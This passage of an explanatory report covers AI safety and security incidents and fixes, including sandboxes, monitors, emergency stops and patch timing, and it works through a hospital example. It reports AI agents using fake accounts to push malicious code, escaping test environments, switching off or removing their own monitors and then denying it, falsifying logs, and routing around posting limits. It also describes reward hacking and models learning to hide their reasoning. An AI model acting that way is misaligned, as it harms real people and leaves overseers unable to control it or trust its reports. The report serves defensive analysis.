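A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute avoids part of that problem because it took place on the live internet. The institute reported on 4 August that it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real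 software developer to approve malicious code.

This connection was intentional, so a misconfigured network can't explain what Mythos 5 did. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being evaluated. If the models could tell, the improvement might not hold outside tests.

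### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Milder versions appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against rewards having steadily taught the habit. In a small number of faulty tasks on simulated websites, Mythos 5 had excused risky actions, such as paying with a colleague's card, by reasoning that nothing was real. A model trained mostly in simulations may come to assume that it is always in one.

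Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and its choice of which to release probably made things worse. One version practised on tasks that it couldn't complete legitimately and earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

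Reward hacking may also have contributed. In a simplified copy of July's breach, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating did so in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that it did so in Mythos 5.

Training errors can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is really considering. Investigators should therefore check whether this happened to the model in question before relying on its explanations.

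### What outsiders have been able to check

Almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. The September account is more critical of Anthropic than the July one, which makes it more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments because they don't have the model.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, METR would also like developers to retrain models without certain data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

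By the time of its September account, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to question employees about confidential matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately assessed the company's broader claims about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

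METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no findings on the four incidents, but the list is incomplete, since it leaves out METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

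## Choosing fixes that do not open another route

Even a confident diagnosis leaves a choice of fixes. After its four break-ins, Anthropic could close the internet connection, watch the tests more closely, retrain the models, or do all of these. It makes sense to start with the fixes that depend least on recognising an attack or on the model's judgement:

1. Remove the dangerous ability or access.
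2. Isolate what remains.
3. Limit what one failure can reach.
4. Detect harmful behaviour and stop it.
5. Rely on the model's own conduct.

Safety engineers have long used a similar order for workplaces, with removing a hazard first and protective clothing last. Most systems need several of these fixes because each leaves some routes open.

| Fix | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
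| Remove an ability or access | Every route that needs it, whether through attack, accident or misalignment | Harm through the abilities that remain |
| Isolate | Routes to and from other systems | Harm inside the boundary, or through a connection that has to stay open |
| Limit the reach of a failure | Large losses from one stolen login, hostile letter or mistake | Small losses, and large ones that build up from many small failures |
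| Detect and stop | Slow or repeated attacks that leave signs | Single fast actions, and attacks that look like normal work |
| Rely on conduct | Some situations that no rule anticipated | Backdoors, successful injections, and stolen copies that someone has retrained |

Removing an ability is also the easiest fix to check, because a tester can try to use the ability and see whether the attempt fails. A fix that relies on the model's behavior is harder to check, because nobody can test that behavior in every situation.

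### The order applied to the hospital

The hospital could begin by removing the assistant's email tool. Staff would send a standard form when a letter left something out, and a hidden instruction could no longer make the assistant email a patient's record. The supplier could also stop retraining the assistant on incoming letters, so that nobody could use a family doctor's account to tamper with the training data. These changes would take up staff time, and the assistant would learn about new drugs more slowly. They would not stop a letter with a false dose or remove a backdoor from the base model.

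The model needs access only to the records system and the draft queue. The hospital can run it on a machine with no other connections, and a tester can check this by trying to reach the internet from that machine. Harmful drafts could still get out through the queue, which has to stay open.

Limiting the assistant's access reduces how many records an attack can expose. If the hospital holds 400,000 records and the assistant's account can open all of them, one successful letter may expose them all. If the software releases only the record of the patient named in the letter, 50 hostile letters expose at most 50 records. But the attacker can name any patient, so the software should also check that the patient belongs to the practice that sent the letter. A limit on doses would similarly cap how wrong a draft could be.

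Monitoring then has fewer problems to detect. The hospital could raise an alarm when one practice sends far more letters than usual, or when several drafts exceed the dose limit. A single well-made letter would trigger neither alarm, so a doctor still has to compare the draft with the original. Finally, the supplier can train the assistant to leave a missing dose blank instead of guessing, which would help with letters nobody had planned for.

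### Safeguards that an attacker can set off

One fix for the empty allergy list is to have the software distinguish "no allergies" from "no answer" and refuse to draft an order when the records system doesn't respond. But an attacker who overloads the records system can then stop it from drafting any orders, and delay was one of the losses on the hospital's list. The fix is still worth making if doctors have another way to look up allergies and can write orders themselves.

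Filters have the same weakness, because an attacker can get someone else's request blocked by adding text that triggers the filter. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), by Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao, describes harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter block over 97% of users' requests. The attacker first has to get the string into those requests, for instance by tampering with a saved template. The same problem arose accidentally in July, when commercial models' filters blocked Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack.

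At the hospital, an attacker could flood the review queue with letters that the filter is certain to flag. If staff spend five minutes on each, 300 letters take 25 hours, and an urgent referral may be waiting behind them. A separate queue for each practice would keep one hijacked account from delaying other practices' letters. Deleting flagged letters automatically would be worse than reviewing them, since one planted phrase could get a genuine referral deleted.

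### When resistance to attack costs accuracy

The best system for ordinary use may not be the best one under attack. Qi and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, which improves a classifier's worst-case performance but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and so less safe to use.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues explained one cause in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose a classifier has to tell two classes apart using one strong clue and 10,000 faint ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time. Each faint clue is a number that averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A single faint clue is nearly worthless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

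An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 turns an average of +0.03 into −0.03, and the sum is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue resists this attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. But it is right only 95% of the time when nobody is attacking. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in a problem like this, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ can be right under attack at most

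$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

of the time, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong clue. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate in ordinary use can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The proof covers an artificial problem, and later results suggest that the loss of accuracy on real images is partly avoidable. Mądry and colleagues' best network classified about 87% of unaltered small photographs correctly, and 46% under attack. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% and 74% on the same set of photographs, using far more computing power. Networks trained without regard to attacks still do better on unaltered photographs, classifying over 99% correctly.

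Adversarial training may worsen more than a model's accuracy on clean photographs. Qi and colleagues cite evidence of a trade-off between resisting attacks and handling natural changes in the input, and Lin and colleagues warn that adversarial training can make a model less fair. A car encounters fog far more often than doctored signs, so its developer should measure performance in fog separately before and after adversarial training.

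Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text or images as AI-generated, raise a similar conflict. According to Qi and colleagues, watermarks help readers when nobody is trying to remove them, but for any watermarked text, a well-informed attacker can find a wording that keeps the meaning and lacks the watermark. If a newspaper treats a missing watermark as proof that a person wrote something, a forger can remove the watermark and pass off AI-generated text as human writing.

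### Protecting alarms and emergency stops

An attacker can try to disable an emergency stop or trigger it. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant used malware called Triton to reach the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware apparently triggered a shutdown by mistake, which exposed the intrusion. Without that mistake, the intruders might have been able to disable the controllers before a real emergency.

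The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases in which AI agents interfered with their monitoring during OpenAI's internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or evading oversight. Whichever explanation is right, an agent shouldn't have permission to change its own monitor.

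Logs need the same protection. METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated from the Hugging Face breach were partly falsified, because agents had learned to make one command look like another. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to do this affected the logs its graders and monitors see. An investigator should therefore ask for a record the agent could not alter.

Making a stop harder to misuse also makes it slower. Suppose two people on call each respond within ten minutes 80% of the time, independently of each other. A stop that both must approve happens within ten minutes only 64% of the time, compared with 96% if either can order it. One person should therefore be able to stop a system, but restarting it should require two. This works only if stopping is safe. The hospital can go back to writing orders by hand, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates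 a new hazard.

### How much to publish

Lin and colleagues note that openness helps people find faults but can also reveal weaknesses to an attacker. OpenAI's agents, for example, planned much of their cheating around the published ExploitGym paper. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

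Giving auditors more access than the public removes much of the conflict. METR and Redwood read full records of what OpenAI's agents did, but could publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Some material can also become public once it is no longer dangerous. OpenAI reported the first flaw in its package store to the store's maker on 6 July, before telling the public about the incident.

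Qi and colleagues report that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear weapons safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because security details could expose its own vulnerabilities. An AI developer can similarly usually publish what a safeguard is meant to stop and how often it fails, while withholding keys and unfixed flaws. A safeguard that works only while its design is secret will fail once the design leaks.

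### Patches that cause outages

A failed patch can do as much damage as an attack. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, American air traffic, several large banks and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) within six days. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes reports that the banks and the NSA traced their outages to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) attributes those reports to three anonymous sources.

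The evidence that such patching caused an outage is stronger for the NSA than for the rest. The Associated Press reported that month that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the agency's outage to the patching. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. Clayton expects more outages as organisations upgrade old systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

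AI makes it harder to time fixes because it finds flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them. McAfee quotes the journalist Nicole Perlroth as saying that people are discovering flaws at three times last year's rate, and that attackers exploit them, on average, a week before a fix or warning is released. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, adds that many businesses have ageing systems not designed for these threats.

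The hospital can compare the two risks. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and three days of testing cut that to 0.2%. If $h$ is the daily chance that an attacker exploits the flaw in the meantime, and a breach costs $r$ times as much as an outage, testing is worthwhile when

$$3\,h\,r < 0.018$$

If a breach and an outage are equally harmful, the hospital should test the patch before installing it unless $h$ is above 0.6% a day. If a breach is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.06%. The hospital can lower $h$ by disconnecting the vulnerable part while it tests the patch, or it can install the patch on a few machines first. Lin and colleagues point out that the patch may introduce new vulnerabilities, so testers should look for those as well as crashes.

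### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Tests of hacking ability need stronger isolation than ordinary use because testers switch off filters that would get in the way, set tasks that reward persistence, and run them thousands of times. Yet before July, these tests lacked safeguards that both companies had given their products. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring, but says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies.

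The table covers the main changes that the two companies described in August. Some of Anthropic's predate the incidents.

| Fix | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an ability or access | Took the package store out of its research sandboxes | Paused hacking tests and higher-risk training tasks while it added protections |
| Isolate | Runs high-risk work in virtual machines, with separate network limits around the sandbox and the wider cluster | Moved high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes |
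| Limit the reach of a failure | Stopped giving new research agents a shared login to the store | Cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data |
| Detect and stop | Expanded the monitoring of agents' reasoning, with staff on call at all hours | Built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Improve conduct | Is extending rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour to more of its training | Repairs or removes training tasks that reward cheating |

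OpenAI also now expects on-call staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, staff traced an alarm to the hacking test and let the test continue. The company is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address how its own incidents began. Before a test, the tester should have the model try to escape from the sandbox, without internet access and under close human supervision. The tester should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. This can be hard for hacking tasks because, as METR notes, it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited.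 Giving the model a working way to give up would help if the tester mistakenly thinks a task has a solution.

Monitoring a model during training can create another problem. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, and a monitor that catches it with probability $m$ triggers a penalty $c$. The expected reward for cheating is

$$1 - c\,m$$

If $c$ is large enough, honest work gets more reward than cheating. But a model that keeps cheating can also raise its reward by lowering $m$, which means learning to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid teaching the model to evade it, but doesn't explain how. OpenAI's plan to discourage unsafe behaviour through rewards could have the same problem.

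Fixing training tasks may matter more than monitoring. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as ways to cheat. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept those faulty tasks in use longer.

### Whether the changes work

Most of the evidence comes from running new monitors on records of old incidents. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its break-ins, and OpenAI found that, in the records it tested, a second model reviewing risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These checks are useful, but a company that builds a monitor after an incident should be able to make it catch that incident.

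Results for monitors that Anthropic built for other purposes are more informative. Anthropic reports that the filters on its Fable 5 model flagged over 40% of the actions in each of the three main break-ins, and one flag is enough to end a session. But hacking tests can't use those filters, because the filters also flag the work the tests are meant to measure.

Another monitor, which checks an agent's actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. The internal model's rate may be low because its break-in looked so much like a normal exercise. After a denial, the agent can try something else, and the monitor prompts the user only after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions would all be denied 29% of the time for Mythos 5, but only about once in 2,900 times for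 the internal model. Real denials probably cluster, so the gap may be smaller.

A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that had instructions to report a result only on Slack. It spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the result on GitHub.

The evidence from after the changes is mixed. The two agents that weakened their monitors did so in October, more than a month after OpenAI published its plan, though OpenAI found and disclosed both cases. That month, outside testers also found new vulnerabilities in its internal monitoring. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing costs for new monitoring, which did not reveal agents' activity on a German wiki. The wiki accounts' names and server traffic suggested a link to OpenAI but did not prove one. Fresh attacks on the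 new sandboxes by people who did not build them would provide better evidence than replays of what happened in July.

### Whether to fix security or the model first

Lin and colleagues call security a prerequisite for safety. Qi and colleagues argue in more detail that attackers will try to disable any safeguard that stands in their way, so a safeguard whose failure would be catastrophic has to hold even in the worst case.

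Others stress the limits of security. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if their motives stay the same. The blogger thezvi also rejects catching increasingly skilful escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution.

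OpenAI's first repair in July supports Cotra's view, since agents found another way out within two days. But the repair was narrow, and a sandbox with no package store would have been much harder to leave. Better training has not been enough by itself either, because Mythos 5.1 still did severe harm in a third of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises.

Security is the better place to start, because developers can close a connection today and check that it is closed, but they can't yet verify a model's motives. Isolation also works against attacks, accidents and misalignment, so it helps even when developers have misdiagnosed the problem. But many agents need to send email, browse the web or change files to be useful, and isolation can't stop them from misusing that access. Developers should give these agents more access only after they have behaved well with less. Developers also shouldn't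 wait for a perfect sandbox before retraining a model, because a model that is rewarded for finding holes will get better at finding them.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Qi and colleagues point out that it lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommends learning from fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security. It also recommends that organisations evaluate both regularly and have a way to switch off a system that behaves outside its intended use. The framework states that the characteristics can conflict, but leaves each organisation to settle the trade-offs. For example, a hospital using the framework would still have to decide what happens when a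 filter blocks an urgent letter.

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models should write a single framework for both safety and security. Their safety measures have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Their security measures have to deal with outside hackers, dishonest employees, and models that might copy themselves out of the developer's systems or sabotage its work. A company that followed the code would therefore have to plan for an intruder like the one at Hugging Face. The code is written for model developers, so it doesn't cover hospitals that buy an assistant.

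Engineers who build ordinary products can also use the review by Tukur and colleagues, which collects 34 guidelines for reducing technical debt in AI systems. Because 26 of the guidelines concern security and only eight concern safety, a team using the list should also check it against the losses on its own map.
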